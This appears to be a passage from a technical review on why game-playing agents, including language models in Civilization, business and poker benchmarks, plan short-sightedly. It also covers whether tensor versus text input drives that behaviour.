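### Plans that agents do not carry out

A second benchmark named *CivBench*, by Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, uses Civilization VI. A language model plays the whole game through 76 software tools and receives only the information it requests. Models from four families completed 23 games against the built-in AI and won three, all by science victory. This sample is too small to rank the models, so the analysis focuses on how they played.

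The models had instructions to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, they did not check at all in the last 20 turns, when they could still have foreseen the defeat.

The models also kept a diary of plans. Andrews and colleagues extracted each concrete commitment, such as producing a certain unit in a certain city, and checked whether it happened within ten turns. The models carried out between 48% and 66% of these commitments, counting partial completion as half. Some of the rest may have been sensible changes of plan. But a slow investment usually takes several steps, and if each had a 60% chance of happening on time, independently of the others, a four-step plan would stay on schedule only 13% of the time. An agent can therefore fail to found cities even after it has identified them as worthwhile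 and written down a plan to found them.

### Do language models look ahead?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning is itself short-sighted. They tested this on questions that a model answers by moving through a network of facts, one link at a time. The task has no chance or hidden information, and each network contained a path to the answer, so failures had to come from how the model chose links. They compared three ways of choosing, all using LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters: taking the link that looked best at each step, keeping several of the best-looking partial paths (beam search), and simulating a few steps ahead before choosing.

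When the model chose step by step, its accuracy fell quickly as the number of links required grew. Beam search helped only a little, but looking ahead slowed the decline. The researchers also marked traps, which are first links that score well but lead away from the answer. Step-by-step choice and beam search often picked traps, while looking ahead did so much less often. The three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the right first link, and all three failed when the researchers forced a trap. The first choice was therefore the main cause of failure, as it would be for an agent that never founds its second city.

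Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by step-wise scores can be arbitrarily bad. If action *a* scores higher than action *b*, one can construct a game in which everything after *a* earns nothing, while *b* leads to a reward of any size *M*. Beam search has the same weakness. If it keeps *B* partial paths, *B* wrong paths with higher initial scores are enough to displace the right one. In the running example, a beam of three would drop the city if the agent could build three types of unit worth 3 points each. In some games, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best action, while every step-wise method earns nothing.

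The proof applies to scores that may contain no information about the future. If each action's score were its true long-term value, picking the highest-scoring action at each step would be the best possible play. A language model trained on text that describes the long-term benefits of early cities may well include some of that value in its scores, so experiments are needed to determine whether it plays short-sightedly. The one-step result also helps little with a city, whose benefits start 20 turns later.

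The paper's method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate what follows each action, uses the results to evaluate the first move, and plans again after every step. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA with FLARE often outperformed GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. Like any search, FLARE would need a simulator in Freeciv and a reliable estimate of the value of the last position it simulates.

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a language model runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. It sets prices, advertises, funds research and negotiates with customers, and the effects of its decisions often appear weeks later. Most models went bankrupt before the end. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million in the best of their three runs, and none matched a simple rule-based program.

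Some of this looks short-sighted, such as Claude Opus 4.7's early shift to cutting spending and preserving cash. But failure in a long task is not in itself evidence of short-sightedness, because the simulation also hides customers' satisfaction, adds noise to the data and changes the market as the company operates. A model that misreads its customers could lose money in 50 days as easily as in 500. The rule-based program's lead shows that a fixed policy suited to the task can outperform general reasoning.

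Training can teach a language model to consider long-term results. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), Xia, Tian and colleagues trained a small language model to play six-player poker, using a reward that estimates the long-run value of each action. The model won 15.8 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per 100 hands, compared with 5.6 for a PPO agent, although PPO won a larger share of hands (25% against 22%). Winning more hands does not always mean winning more money, just as a higher visible score does not always mean a better final outcome. However, the comparison covers only 10,000 hands, and poker winnings fluctuate so much that the difference could be mostly luck.

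### Does tensor input cause short-sighted play?

The best-known short-sighted agent in CivRealm received its input as tensors, and it is unclear whether text would have prevented the problem. The input format isn't part of the return, the discount or the training targets, so it can't directly make an agent prefer early rewards. It could do so indirectly, by hiding information the agent needs or by leaving the agent without useful knowledge at the start.

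The strongest evidence against blaming tensor input for short-sighted play is the superhuman Generals.io agent, which learned from tensors to make investments with delayed benefits. Text input doesn't guarantee foresight either. The language-model planners in the SAGA experiments built armies and neglected buildings, and even frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra misjudged most of Freeciv's scoreboard traps.

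The best counterargument is that text gives an agent prior knowledge. The Civilization II experiment comes closest to testing this, because the programs with and without the manual played the same game with the same search. The manual raised the share of full-length games won from 31.5% to 65.4%, and helped most in the opening, when founding cities matters most. But both versions still played a rush strategy, which their reward and short roll-outs favoured, so the manual made the program better at that strategy without changing it. Part of the benefit also came from features that even a shuffled manual supplied.

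Whether the input is text or a tensor, how it presents the game matters. When Jin and colleagues replaced SAGA's statements about distance and threats with raw observations, the average number of cities fell from 8.9 to 5.0, even though the input was still text. A tensor that omits the turn limit or cuts off a long list of cities can similarly lack information an agent needs to judge an investment. Designers should check for such problems before changing the format.

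Cost also limits how far text can replace experience. Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS-120B costs about $0.86 per game when it only sets the strategy. At that price, the roughly 55 million games the Generals.io agent played would cost about $47 million. When a language model makes every decision, as in the Civilization VI benchmark, a game costs $31 to $229.

A combined agent could use a language model for the few strategic decisions and a tensor-based policy for the many small ones. Chen and colleagues propose replacing the built-in AI with such a policy, and Jin and colleagues suggest training small policies to replace SAGA's controllers. Neither team has tested this. The small policies would still need a reward that doesn't penalize them for carrying out a slow plan, or they would learn to act against the language model's plan.

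A designer who suspects that the tensor format is causing short-sighted play can test this without a language model by first training the agent to imitate complete games by players who expand. If the agent then keeps founding cities during reinforcement learning, it had lacked knowledge or experience, and the designer can keep the tensor format. If it stops founding them again, the reward, the discount and the value estimate are more likely causes than the input.
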